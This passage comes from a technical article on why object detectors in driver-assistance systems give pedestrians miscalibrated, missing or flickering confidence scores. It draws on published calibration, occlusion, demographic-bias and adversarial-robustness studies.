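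Montoya and colleagues quote earlier researchers who warned that detectors mistake unknown objects for known ones "often with very high confidence". That seems right for a giraffe that looks like a horse. For a mattress or a fallen crate, the newer results suggest that the detector is more likely to draw no box at all.

### Why training inflates the logits

A detector might give a person standing astride a bicycle at a red light logits of 2 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for background. As before, softmax gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.67. Tripling the logits to 6, 3 and 0 raises that score to 0.95, even though the classes stay in the same order and the image contains no new evidence.

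Training encourages this change. If the annotator labelled the person a pedestrian, tripling the logits cuts the logarithmic penalty from 0.41 to 0.05. As the correct class's logit rises, the penalty falls at a rate of 1 − p, where p is that class's score. The rate is 0.33 at a score of 0.67 and 0.05 at 0.95. It never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the logits apart after the answer is right.

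When the detector's answer is wrong, larger logits increase the penalty. If the annotator labelled the person a cyclist, tripling the logits raises the penalty from 1.41 to 3.05. For a group of boxes with these same logits, some labelled pedestrian and the rest cyclist, tripling the logits lowers the total penalty only if more than about 82% are labelled pedestrian.

However, a large network can get nearly all of its training images right, partly by memorising them. Of the thousand look-alike candidates described earlier, 700 were pedestrians, so the best score for each was 0.7. A network with enough weights can tell them apart by irrelevant details, such as a particular crack in the pavement, and move the pedestrians' scores towards 1 and the other 300 scores towards 0. Those details don't help with new images, so the network will be right less often than in training, but it may still give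 scores near 0 or 1.

Szegedy and colleagues explained in 2016, in a passage that Melotti and colleagues quote, that training towards a target of exactly 1 encourages a large gap between the highest logit and the others. According to Huseljic and colleagues, Guo and colleagues (2017) found that newer, more accurate image classifiers gave overconfident scores, and improved those scores with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant. This is good evidence that the overall size of the logits is part of the problem. But when Melotti and colleagues applied temperature scaling and five other methods to one of their classifiers, most of the seated people, trees and poles still got high scores, so the size of the logits isn't the whole problem.

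The loss function can also inflate scores without any memorising. DETR, as described earlier, divides the penalty for its "no object" slots by ten. Suppose that a set of slots with identical features contains real objects q of the time. With a weight w on the background penalty, the score with the lowest average penalty is

p = q / (q + w(1 − q)).

With w = 1, the best score is q. With w = 0.1, the best score is 0.91 for slots that hold an object half the time and 0.71 for slots that hold one a fifth of the time. A detector trained with w = 0.1 could therefore be badly overconfident even if it fitted its training data exactly as intended.

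Huseljic and colleagues tested the effect by retraining the last layers of DETR 100 times, using larger background weights, and the scores became better calibrated. In a small test with only giraffes and elephants, the best weight was 8.6, not the 1 expected from the formula, so something else was probably also raising the object scores. The focal loss has the opposite effect and can leave a detector underconfident.

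### Certainty far from the training images

A network's scores do not necessarily fall as its input becomes less like anything in the training data. In *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved this for a common type of network in an extreme case.

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is a simple component that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Let x be an input, such as all the pixel values of an image in one long list, and let αx be the same list with every number multiplied by α. The theorem states that for almost every x, and for every margin ε > 0, however small, there is a multiplier α and a class k such that

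score of class k at αx ≥ 1 − ε.

As α grows without limit, the highest softmax score approaches 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have logits that respond identically to changes in the input. Two such logits would be very unusual in a trained network.

The proof relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. Each unit is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many on-off patterns, and each pattern applies in one straight-sided region of the input space. As α grows, the input moves outwards along a straight line, crosses a finite number of boundaries and then stays in a single region. From there on, the gap between any two logits changes at a constant rate.

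Suppose that in this last region the logits for two classes are 0.3α + 1 and 0.1α + 2. At α = 5 they are equal and each class scores 0.5. At α = 20 the gap is 3, and the first class scores 0.95. At α = 50 the gap is 9, and it scores 0.9999. The gap keeps growing with α, so the score approaches 1 however unfamiliar the input becomes.

The theorem doesn't imply that every strange object on a road will get a high score. Multiplying an image by α makes it brighter, but a camera's pixel values have a maximum, so a real image can't be scaled very far. A horse-drawn cart may be unfamiliar to the detector and still have pixel values well inside the usual range. The theorem also doesn't determine which class gets the highest score. In a detector with a softmax, it might be "background", and the detector would miss the object. With sigmoids, all the logits could fall, leaving every class score near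 zero.

The proof doesn't cover every detector either. YOLOv4, for example, uses a smooth function called Mish instead of ReLU, and transformers rescale their features between layers, so their logits needn't grow linearly. But the theorem does show that softmax scores don't automatically fall with distance from the training data, so an engineer who wants that behaviour has to build it in.

### People who are only pictures

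The man pictured on the bus shelter belongs to a known class, and his image should get a high score because it has a face, a coat and two legs. A class score measures how well the pixels match what annotators called a pedestrian. The label is wrong only because safe driving depends on whether a person is physically there.

Annotation rules can exempt a detector from any penalty for mistaking an image of a person for a real pedestrian. For CityPersons, a set of pedestrian labels for European street images, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) had annotators mark people on posters and reflections in windows as regions to ignore. A box in such a region counts as neither right nor wrong. This is reasonable for comparing how well detectors recognise human shapes, but a detector could score every person on a poster at 0.95 without affecting its average precision or calibration error. If training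 skips the same regions, the detector isn't trained to score them lower either.

Training on more images with posters labelled as background would help when the poster has a frame, is an unusual size or shows no feet on the ground. It would help less with a life-size photograph behind glass, which can look almost exactly like a real man there. From a single image, the best possible score would be the share of figures that look like this and are real people.

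Other clues work for some look-alikes and fail for others. Distance measurements, such as those lidar makes with laser pulses, could reveal that a poster is flat. But a statue has the same depth as a person, and a few seconds of video won't distinguish it from someone standing still. A reflection in a shop window moves like a person because it shows a real person who is somewhere else. If a statue is in the middle of the lane, the car should stop anyway, so the wrong label might still lead to the right action.

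### The right label on a badly placed box

A score of 0.95 can also belong to a real pedestrian whose box is in the wrong place. The usual training target for the class score is 1 even when the box fits loosely, so the score needn't fall as the fit gets worse. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN also use the same features from inside a candidate box to compute the class score and to shift the box. The score therefore applies to the original box, but the car's software receives the shifted one.

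A small error in pixels can matter a great deal. One simple way to estimate an object's distance from a single camera is to measure how many pixels below the horizon it touches the road. For a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the distance in metres is 1,500 divided by that number. A pedestrian who is 1.75 metres tall and 30 metres away appears about 58 pixels tall, with their feet 50 pixels below the horizon.

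If dark shoes blend into wet asphalt and the box ends 10 pixels too high, the calculation places the pedestrian at 37.5 metres instead of 30. A car at 50 km/h covers those 7.5 metres in about half a second. The class score need not change, and the box still overlaps the true one by 0.83, enough to count as correct under the usual requirement of 0.5 and even under 0.75.

Some detectors report a separate uncertainty for the box's position, but this also needs to be checked. Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) tested one such lidar detector in *Can We Trust You?* and found that its uncertainties were miscalibrated too.

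### Deliberate manipulation

Researchers have deliberately made detectors miss real objects and report objects that weren't there. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) altered real stop signs with printed patterns, leaving them recognisable to a person, and filmed them. Outdoors, YOLOv2 failed to recognise the sign in 72.5% of video frames when a poster covered it and in 63.5% when it had only stickers on it.

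The poster also worked against Faster R-CNN, although the researchers had designed it for YOLOv2. It hid the sign in 85.9% of frames in the laboratory but only 40.2% outdoors, so laboratory results can overstate the danger on a street. In early tests of the opposite effect, harmless-looking stickers made a detector report objects that did not exist.

Projected pictures can also fool complete driver-assistance systems. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) projected an image of a pedestrian onto a road, and a Tesla Model X using Autopilot braked. The car also stopped when they briefly showed a road sign within an advertisement on a digital billboard. A Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns the driver, gave false notifications in similar tests. These experiments measured the systems' behavior, not their internal confidence scores. The picture of the pedestrian needed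 no special pattern, so it is more like the bus-shelter advertisement than the altered stop signs.

Both kinds of test are several years old, and a success rate against YOLOv2 is a poor estimate of the rate against a 2026 detector. The tests still show that a detector's output can change drastically while the object stays the same.

### Are detectors overconfident in general?

Melotti and colleagues ran two detectors on 3,739 scenes from KITTI, a collection of driving recordings, to see how high false detections score. The detectors were YOLOv4, which works on camera images, and SECOND, which works on lidar measurements. The table gives the average scores and the calibration error they calculated for each detector.

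| Detector | Correct boxes | False detections | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv4, camera | 0.947 | 0.788 | 0.007 |
| SECOND, lidar | 0.860 | 0.258 | 0.196 |

YOLOv4's false detections scored high on average, and their scores were close together, with a variance of 0.013. Given this mean and variance, at least seven in ten must have scored above 0.6, whatever the exact shape of the distribution. For SECOND, the same calculation gives fewer than one in five. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore remove most of SECOND's false detections but keep most of YOLOv4's.

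The type of sensor alone doesn't explain the difference. When Melotti and colleagues converted the lidar measurements into images and trained YOLOv4 on them, the scores of its false detections averaged about 0.87, even higher than with the camera. These averages also depend on how many low-scoring boxes each program discards beforehand. If a program discards everything below 0.5, its false detections can't average 0.258.

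The researchers describe YOLOv4's high-scoring false detections as overconfidence, but that is doubtful because its calibration error, in the last column of the table, is only 0.007. If about 94% of YOLOv4's boxes were correct, an average score of 0.94 across all of them would be right. A well-calibrated detector can still give false detections high scores, as long as there are few of them. SECOND has a much larger calibration error, possibly because it returns many boxes with scores around 0.25 that are almost never right. A car with a threshold of 0.6 would discard those boxes, so they would do no harm.

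The group's proposed replacement for the sigmoid reduced the average score of false detections on images made from lidar, but on camera images the average rose slightly, from 0.788 to 0.806.

Küppers writes that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and research on classifiers supports this. For detectors, the result can depend on the stage at which the scores are measured. Huseljic and colleagues measured Faster R-CNN's scores before and after the step that removes weak and duplicate boxes. In their test with two animal classes, the same network's scores for both classes were too low before this step and too high after it.

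Removing duplicate boxes can make a detector's scores too high. Suppose ten boxes surround a real pedestrian and two surround a poster, all with scores of 0.8. Ten of the twelve are correct, or 83%, so the scores are slightly too low. Non-maximum suppression then removes the duplicates, leaving one box for the pedestrian and one for the poster. Now only half are correct, so a score of 0.8 is far too high. The car receives only the remaining boxes, so 50% is the relevant figure for driving.

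DETR, which skips this clean-up, had smaller errors than the full Faster R-CNN process in all three of the researchers' tests on familiar kinds of image, though it was still overconfident about giraffes and elephants. It looked worse than Faster R-CNN on a reliability diagram because it was overconfident in the middle of the score range. Its average error was lower because few boxes had those scores. Most scores were near 0 or 1, where they were usually right.

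## Why can a real pedestrian get a low score, or none?

In the street example from the first section, a lower threshold could recover the woman behind the van, but not the pedestrian who got no box. Both failures also happen in daylight on ordinary streets.

### Low score or no box?

Testing the same detector at several thresholds shows how many misses a lower threshold could recover. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors this way on 34,720 street images from 31 European cities, with 194,909 labelled pedestrians, all more than 60 pixels tall. The table shows the share of these pedestrians that four of the detectors missed. YOLOv12-S is a general-purpose detector, and the other three specialise in pedestrians.

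| Detector | Missed at threshold 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.50 | At 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv12-S | 5.9% | 19.8% | 31.3% | 62.0% |
| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |

At a threshold of 0.25, YOLOv12-S missed 19.8% of the pedestrians. When the researchers accepted every box, it still missed 5.9%. So about 70% of the people it missed at 0.25 had a box whose score was too low. Across all eight detectors, this share ranged from 50% to 85%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because a detector's lowest-scoring boxes are close to random guesses and a few will land on a pedestrian by luck. A car that accepted every box would also constantly brake for false detections.

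Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, examined two detectors to find the step at which they lost each missed object. They used COCO photographs, all object classes and a threshold of 0.3. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. The table divides those misses by cause.

| What went wrong | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | Could a lower threshold help? |
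| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No candidate box fitted the object | 20% | 6% | no |
| The network moved a good candidate off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% | no |
| Boxes fitted, but every class scored below 0.3 | 58% | 78% | often |
| A box fitted, but only a wrong class passed 0.3 | 12% | 9.5% | sometimes |
| Suppression deleted a correct box | 7% | 7% | no |

The largest group in both detectors is objects that the network scored as background. In Faster R-CNN, the first stage had reliably picked out these objects as worth examining, but the second stage rejected them. The network had therefore computed evidence that something was there, even though the car would receive no usable box.

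*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) shows why a detector's scores don't give a reliable probability that a stretch of road without boxes is empty. Suppose each pixel has a 0.1% chance of belonging to an object. Treating 1,000 pixels as independent gives a 37% chance that the whole region is empty, even if such regions are really empty 99% of the time. For regions of size 1,000, the calibration error of Faster R-CNN and another detector, CenterNet, was 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. A correction fitted to that size reduced the error to 0.002, but the error for other sizes was about as bad as before.

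### Too few pixels

A distant pedestrian covers only a few cells of a detector's feature grid. A person's height in the image is the camera's focal length in pixels times their real height, divided by their distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, someone 1.7 metres tall is 34 pixels high at 50 metres and 17 at 100 metres. If the grid has one cell for every 8 pixels, that is about four cells at 50 metres and two at 100. The person is about half a metre wide, or 10 pixels at 50 metres, so nearly every cell that covers them also covers some of the road or wall behind them.

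Many detectors shrink the image before they process it. When a detector shrinks an image from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide, the person at 50 metres is 11 pixels tall. A car at 50 km/h covers those 50 metres in 3.6 seconds.

Hüger (2026) gives an extreme example in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*. YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8 model, missed 95.5% of the labelled pedestrians in 200 randomly chosen front-camera images from the Zenseact Open Dataset. Hüger reduced the images to an input size of 640 pixels and used a threshold of 0.25. Darkness can't explain the misses, because only 0.2% of the images in the pool counted as night scenes.

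YOLOv12-S missed only 19.8% of pedestrians at the same threshold in the European test. The models and images differ, but much of the gap probably comes from which pedestrians each test counted. The European test left out everyone under 60 pixels tall, which for the camera above means everyone beyond about 28 metres. Hüger left out only objects that annotators had marked as unclear. A published miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without the minimum height. Hüger describes the experiment as a proof of concept for choosing test images, not a benchmark of detectors, so 95.5% shouldn't be read as a production car's miss rate.

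The same position error also matters more for a small box than for a large one. If a box is 4 pixels too far to one side, its overlap with a person 10 pixels wide is 0.43, so it counts as wrong under the usual rule. For a nearby person 40 pixels wide, the same error leaves an overlap of 0.82.

Lowering the threshold finds more small objects, but the added false detections can cancel the benefit. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) studies detectors that accept class names as free text instead of using a fixed list. Finding half of the small objects required a threshold of 0.129, which is 3.7 times lower than for large objects. But even the best separate threshold for small objects improved F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by only 0.001, compared with 0.102 for large objects.

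### Hidden legs and crowded pavements

The woman behind the van is close enough to appear large in the image, but the van hides most of her. Detection also depends on which part of the body is hidden. The European images have labels for 17 points on each pedestrian's body, including whether each is visible. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 0.25, a hidden hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points. The increase was 12.2 points for a hidden shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 for a hidden eye, ear or nose. A person standing behind a parked car, with only the head and shoulders showing, is therefore close to the worst case.

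The figure for the head probably underestimates the effect of an object covering it, because the labels also count an eye or nose as hidden when the person is facing away, and the detectors found people seen from behind more reliably than people facing the camera.

The effect also varies a lot between detectors. A hidden left ankle added 32.7 points to the miss rate of YOLOv12-S but only 6.4 to that of Cascade R-CNN. Labelling may explain some of this difference. YOLOv12-S was trained on COCO, whose boxes enclose only the visible part of a person, while pedestrian datasets such as CityPersons usually estimate the whole body. If a detector draws a perfect box around the visible top third of someone, its overlap with the whole-body box is 0.33, and the test records a miss. A car using this box would still detect the person, although it might misjudge the distance. Further training on CityPersons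 reduced the effect of the hidden ankle on YOLOv12-S to 20.9 points.

Posture has a smaller effect. On average, the eight detectors missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people with their legs apart or knees bent. They missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people facing the camera and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. These differences kept the same direction among pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, so distance doesn't explain them. Missing people seen from the side matters because people crossing in front of a car usually appear side-on.

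In crowds, non-maximum suppression can also delete a real pedestrian's box because it overlaps a higher-scoring one. If one pedestrian stands partly behind another, and their boxes are the same size, 40 pixels wide, with one shifted 10 pixels sideways from the other, the overlap is 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, non-maximum suppression deletes the lower-scoring box, even if its score is 0.9. It keeps both boxes only if the shift is more than about 13 pixels, a third of their width.

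Lowering the operating threshold can't restore the deleted box. Raising the suppression limit to 0.7 would keep it, but would also leave more duplicate boxes around people standing alone. Losing the box often does limited harm, because the car can still detect that someone is there from the remaining box. It matters more if the person behind is the one who steps into the road.

### One person, two classes

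A person pushing a bicycle can resemble both a pedestrian and a cyclist, so a softmax detector may split the score between the two classes. If the logits are 2 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 0 for background, the scores are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The two person classes total 0.94, but a threshold of 0.5 would discard both labels.

With sigmoids, a person pushing a bicycle could score high as both a pedestrian and a cyclist. But annotators usually give each person one label, and if they label half of these people pedestrians and the other half cyclists, training will push both scores towards 0.5. Software could add the two scores, but only if the detector's output still contains both and the labels are mutually exclusive.

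In the COCO test by Miller and colleagues, confusion between classes caused 12% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 9.5% of RetinaNet's. These shares were 44 and 55 percentage points higher, respectively, on images of books, bottles and cups that someone was turning in front of a robot. Miller and colleagues suggest that the training images contained too few of these viewpoints. People on the street also appear in unusual positions, such as bending over a pram or sitting on a kerb, but results for household objects are only weak evidence about how detectors handle pedestrians.

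Giving a pedestrian the wrong label is often less serious than giving them no box. A car that brakes for cyclists will also brake for a pedestrian labelled "cyclist" if the cyclist score passes the threshold.

### What training does to doubtful cases

The loss functions that keep empty boxes from dominating training can also lower the scores of real pedestrians. In the earlier focal-loss example, the best score fell from 0.70 to 0.58. That example left out RetinaNet's second weighting factor, which multiplies the penalties for objects by 0.25 and those for background by 0.75. The table shows the best scores with both factors included.

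| Share that are pedestrians | Best score, plain logarithmic loss | Best score, RetinaNet's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

With this loss, boxes that are right nine times in ten should score only 0.60. The loss raises scores only when fewer than about a third of the candidates are pedestrians. A finished detector won't match the table exactly, because memorising the training images pushes scores back towards 0 and 1. In the COCO test, RetinaNet classified far more objects as background than Faster R-CNN did, but the loss may not be the cause. Miller and colleagues attribute the difference to RetinaNet's lack of a first stage that filters out empty boxes.

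Labeling also causes some low scores. Annotators often mark tiny or mostly hidden people as "ignore", and a common test standard for pedestrian detectors counts only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion. If training skips the people marked "ignore", the detector isn't penalized for missing them. Overlooking people entirely is worse, because training then treats a correct box around them as background. If annotators overlook three in ten distant pedestrians, the score that best fits the labels drops to 0.7 for all pedestrians who look like them, even if every one is real.

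Annotators also disagree about what they see. If four out of ten annotators call a blurred shape by the roadside a pedestrian, a majority vote labels it "not a pedestrian". The training target is then 0, although 0.4 would describe the evidence better. If a single randomly chosen annotator labeled each image instead, the labels for many such shapes would average 0.4.

Tao, Luo and colleagues studied this problem in image and language classifiers in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026). They corrected the scores of already trained networks using different kinds of labels. One randomly chosen annotation per case worked as well as the full set of opinions, while majority votes gave worse results. In an artificial example where opinion on some cases was split 70 to 30, a correction based on the majority label seemed to reduce the calibration error from 3.3% to 1.1%, but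 the error measured against the actual spread of opinion rose from 6.3% to 9.6%. They didn't test detectors, but a detector trained on majority votes has the same kind of target.

Distant pedestrians can also score lower when a detector's scores are trained to reflect overlap as well as class. If the network can't locate a person's outline to within 4 pixels, the target score might be 0.43 for the distant pedestrian from the earlier example and 0.82 for the nearby one. The two scores would differ even if the network had equally good evidence that both people were there. *Better Sampling, towards Better End-to-end Small Object Detection* (2024) proposes a target for small objects that also depends on how closely the predicted box matches the true one in area. That may well produce better boxes, but it makes the score even less useful for deciding whether anyone is in the road.

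### Does the score depend on size and position?

If a detector is right about distant pedestrians less often, a calibrated score for them should be lower, so a lower score isn't necessarily a bias. The scores are biased when boxes with the same score are right at different rates depending on their type, for example if small boxes that score 0.5 are right 70% of the time and large boxes that score 0.5 are right 40%.

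*The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (Gilg, Teepe and colleagues, 2021) reports differences of this kind between small, medium and large boxes. It also proves that ranking boxes from most to least likely to be correct gives the highest expected average precision. The bias therefore damages the ranking as well as the calibration. In the example above, small boxes scoring 0.49 would rank below large ones scoring 0.5, even though the small ones would probably be right more often.

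To estimate how much the box-size bias lowers accuracy, researchers corrected the scores separately for each range of box sizes. Average precision on COCO rose by 0.5 points for a small version of CenterNet, 0.3 for a large version and 0.3 for a small YOLOv3. It rose by only 0.04 for YOLOv5X, the most accurate detector in that comparison, and fell slightly for Faster R-CNN. The bias looked much the same on the training images, so unfamiliar scenes aren't the cause.

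These are small effects on a ranking measure, and they don't measure how far off an individual pedestrian's score is. In one reported test with CenterNet, no small "person" box scored above 0.86. This shows that people who appeared small in the image got lower scores, but not that those scores were too low.

Küppers and colleagues estimated the effect of box size more directly. For SSD, a fast one-stage detector, the calibration error was 11.4% when they grouped the boxes by score, width and height. A correction based on the score alone reduced this only to 10.7%, while one that also used the box's width and height reduced it to 4.7%. For Faster R-CNN, most of the error was general overconfidence. The score-only correction reduced its error from 18.3% to 5.2%, and adding box size reduced it to 3.7%.

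Position mattered less. With boxes grouped by score and position, the simple correction reduced Faster R-CNN's error from 18.9% to 5.1%, and also using position lowered it only slightly further, to 4.6%. In later work on Faster R-CNN, Küppers found that pedestrian scores were too high at every level, especially near the edges of the image. A pedestrian near the edge was more likely to have a score that was too high than one that was too low. As a result, a threshold that works in the middle of the image will let through more false detections near the edges.

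The evidence on position comes from detectors designed in 2015 and 2016, and may not apply to YOLO26 or RF-DETR. The evidence on size is more recent. In the 2026 study of free-text detectors, the average calibration gap was 0.38 for small objects and 0.21 for large ones. Together with the results for YOLOv5X, this suggests that better detectors can have less of the bias, but that a new design doesn't necessarily remove it.

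### Which people do detectors miss most often?

If detectors miss small or unusual figures more often, they may also miss some groups of people more often. In the largest test of this, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues ran eight detectors on 8,311 images from four sets of street photographs. Four were general detectors, including RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, and four specialised in pedestrians. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as male or female and as a child or an adult, and a third settled disagreements. One of the image sets already had labels for skin tone. The test used pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall who were fully or almost fully visible.

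The first preprint, from 2023, reported a large difference by skin tone, but the final version, published in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, did not. The table compares the average miss rates. The second column covers only images without rain, so the figures to compare are the gaps within each column.

| Groups compared | First preprint, all images | Final version, without rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
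| Children and adults | 46.6% and 26.9% | 39.2% and 17.9% |
| Dark and light skin | 38.6% and 31.1% | 25.9% and 25.5% |
| Women and men | 24.3% and 23.2% | 16.4% and 16.7% |

YOLOX and RetinaNet produced almost all of the skin-tone gap in the preprint. YOLOX missed 38.8% of people with dark skin and 8.1% of those with light skin, while RetinaNet missed 38.8% and 10.8%. The average gap for the other six detectors was about 0.2 percentage points. In the final version's images without rain, the gap reversed for both YOLOX and RetinaNet, with YOLOX missing 3.5% of people with dark skin and 4.2% of those with light skin. These results don't support treating the claim in the preprint's title as a finding about pedestrian detectors in general.

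*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) had also reported worse detection of people with darker skin. Li and colleagues object that it used only one dataset. Their own skin-tone comparison has the same weakness, as all 789 people with dark skin and 2,724 with light skin come from one dataset, BDD100K. Skin tone is also hard to judge on a person 50 pixels tall, and it may be correlated with differences in lighting, clothing or neighbourhood. This evidence doesn't establish a general gap in daylight, but it doesn't rule one out for a particular detector. The difference between women and men was small in both versions, although the preprint reported a gap of 3.5 points at night.

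The result for children is much stronger. In the preprint, all eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, and the gap remained in the final version. Even Faster R-CNN, which had the lowest miss rate for both groups, missed 28.3% of children and 6.9% of adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandao, 2019) had already found that older detectors performed clearly worse on children than on adults.

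Size is the obvious explanation for why detectors miss children more often than adults. A 1.1-metre child 50 metres away is 22 pixels high, the same as a 1.7-metre adult at 77 metres. Li and colleagues found that both children and undetected pedestrians tended to have smaller boxes, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Children may also be rare in the training images, and their proportions differ from those of adults. The test images contained 591 children and 19,524 adults. To check whether this imbalance explained the gap, the researchers removed up to 80% of the adults at random, and the gap stayed. However, this changed only the test images, so it can't show what would happen if a detector were trained on more children.

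These studies used publicly available detectors, not the software of a particular car, so the exact percentages won't apply to cars on the road. Comparing children and adults with the same height in pixels would help separate the explanations. If the gap disappeared, a sharper camera or a less heavily reduced image should help, but if it remained, that would suggest the training images are the cause.

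## Why does the score for the same person change from frame to frame?

A driver-assistance camera takes roughly 24 to 60 images, or frames, a second. Many detectors process each frame by itself, so a pedestrian's score of 0.7 in one frame has no influence on the score in the next. The calculation isn't random, so the same image always gives the same scores. If the score of a man standing at the kerb keeps changing, the images of him must differ, often in ways a person wouldn't notice.

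### How a threshold turns small changes into flicker

If these differences move the man's pedestrian logit back and forth between −0.5 and 0.5, a sigmoid gives him scores between 0.38 and 0.62. At an operating threshold of 0.5, the software keeps his box in some frames and discards it in others. *ALBIREO* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) calls a brief miss of this kind "detector flicker".

The same change in the logit matters much less for a pedestrian in plain view. Logits between 2.5 and 3.5 give scores between 0.92 and 0.97, which pass almost any threshold. The sigmoid is steepest where the score is 0.5, so mid-range scores are the least steady. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would stop this man's detection from flickering, but other detections, real and false, that score around 0.25 would start to flicker instead.

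*PTC-IoU* (2026) proposes a measure of steadiness that needs no labelled images. It matches the boxes in two neighbouring frames, adds up the lower score from each matched pair, and divides that sum by the total of all scores in both frames minus the same sum. For example, if a detector gives two cars 0.9 and 0.8, then gives the first car 0.7 in the next frame and misses the second, the result is 0.7 / (2.4 − 0.7), or 0.41. A perfectly steady detector would get 1, but its boxes could still be wrong. A detector that reported the man in the bus-shelter advertisement at 0.95 in every frame would also get 1.

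### A shift of one pixel

A person's position in a car's camera image changes in almost every frame. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and records 30 frames a second, someone walking across the road 30 metres away moves about 1.6 pixels per frame. If the front of the car dips by a tenth of a degree, the whole image shifts by 1.7 pixels.

Such a shift changes the features because the network shrinks the image in steps. One common step, max pooling, keeps only the largest value in each block of neighbouring cells. For example, pooling the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 in blocks of two cells gives 0 1 0. If the pattern moves one cell to the right, the row becomes 0 0 0 1 1 0 and pooling gives 0 1 1, so the pattern now looks twice as wide. If it moves one more cell, pooling gives 0 0 1, which is the first result shifted by one cell.

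*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found this pattern in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Accuracy peaked when the shift was a multiple of the block size and fell at shifts in between. A detector shrinks the image several times, until one cell covers 8, 16 or more pixels, so most small shifts are not multiples of that size.

Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, measured the effect on whole detectors. They placed each COCO photograph on a slightly larger black background in four positions, at most one pixel apart in each direction, so every version showed the complete photograph. For each photograph, they then chose the position that gave the best overall result and, separately, the one that gave the worst. The table shows average precision with a required overlap of 0.5.

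| Detector | Original position | Worst positions | Best positions | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 |

These gaps are larger than a typical one-pixel shift would cause in a benchmark, because the test uses the best or worst position for each photograph. With random positions, the gains and losses would mostly cancel across photographs, but they can't for a single pedestrian, who is in one position at a time. In one published example, RetinaNet labelled the same animal an elephant in one position and a cow in another.

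The coarse output grid explains little of the gap. CenterNet normally makes one prediction for every four pixels in each direction. When Manfredi and Wang had it make one prediction per pixel, the gap only fell from 8.1 to 7.6 points. Blurring the features slightly before each shrinking step helped more, reducing the gap for Faster R-CNN from 6.4 to 4.6 points.

Those detectors are old, and larger networks trained on more images are steadier. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested image classifiers with shifts like those of a turning camera, where a column of pixels leaves on one side and a new one enters on the other. A random one-pixel shift changed the label of 5.5% of images with ResNet-50, a backbone that many detectors use, and 2.4% with DINOv2, a much newer network. With the most damaging one-pixel shift instead of a random one, the figures rose to about 14% and 7%.

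Counting how often a classifier's label changes understates the problem for a detector, because a detection disappears as soon as its score drops below the threshold, even if the top class stays the same. In an example from the same study, DINOv2's probability for "golf ball" changed drastically when the image shifted by a few pixels, although the ball stayed in full view.

### Posture and competing boxes

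A walking person also changes shape. In the test on European street images, detectors missed people more often when their legs were together, and a walker's legs come together with every step. That test compared different people, so it doesn't prove that one walker's score rises and falls with each step, but it probably does.

Non-maximum suppression can also remove a box when no score has changed. In the earlier example of two overlapping pedestrians, it keeps both boxes when they are 14 pixels apart but deletes one when they are 13 pixels apart.

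For a person standing alone, the detector produces several candidate boxes and keeps the one with the highest score. If one scores 0.71 and another 0.70, a tiny change in the image can reverse their order. The person still has a box, but its position shifts slightly, and the software that estimates speed can register the shift as movement.

### Flicker in a scene where nothing moves

In *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the causes of flicker one at a time. They pointed fixed cameras at a scene of model people and cars, so that nothing moved, and counted how many objects YOLOv5 detected correctly in each frame. The count still changed by up to 17.4% of the objects in the scene between consecutive frames.

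Taking images directly from the camera, without video compression, reduced this maximum to 13.0%. The researchers then replaced a fluorescent lamp, which flickers 120 times a second, with flicker-free light, and the maximum fell to 8.7%. Most of their figures would fit a scene of 23 objects, where 8.7% would be two objects appearing or disappearing between one frame and the next. Over ten frames, the count still varied by up to 13.0%.

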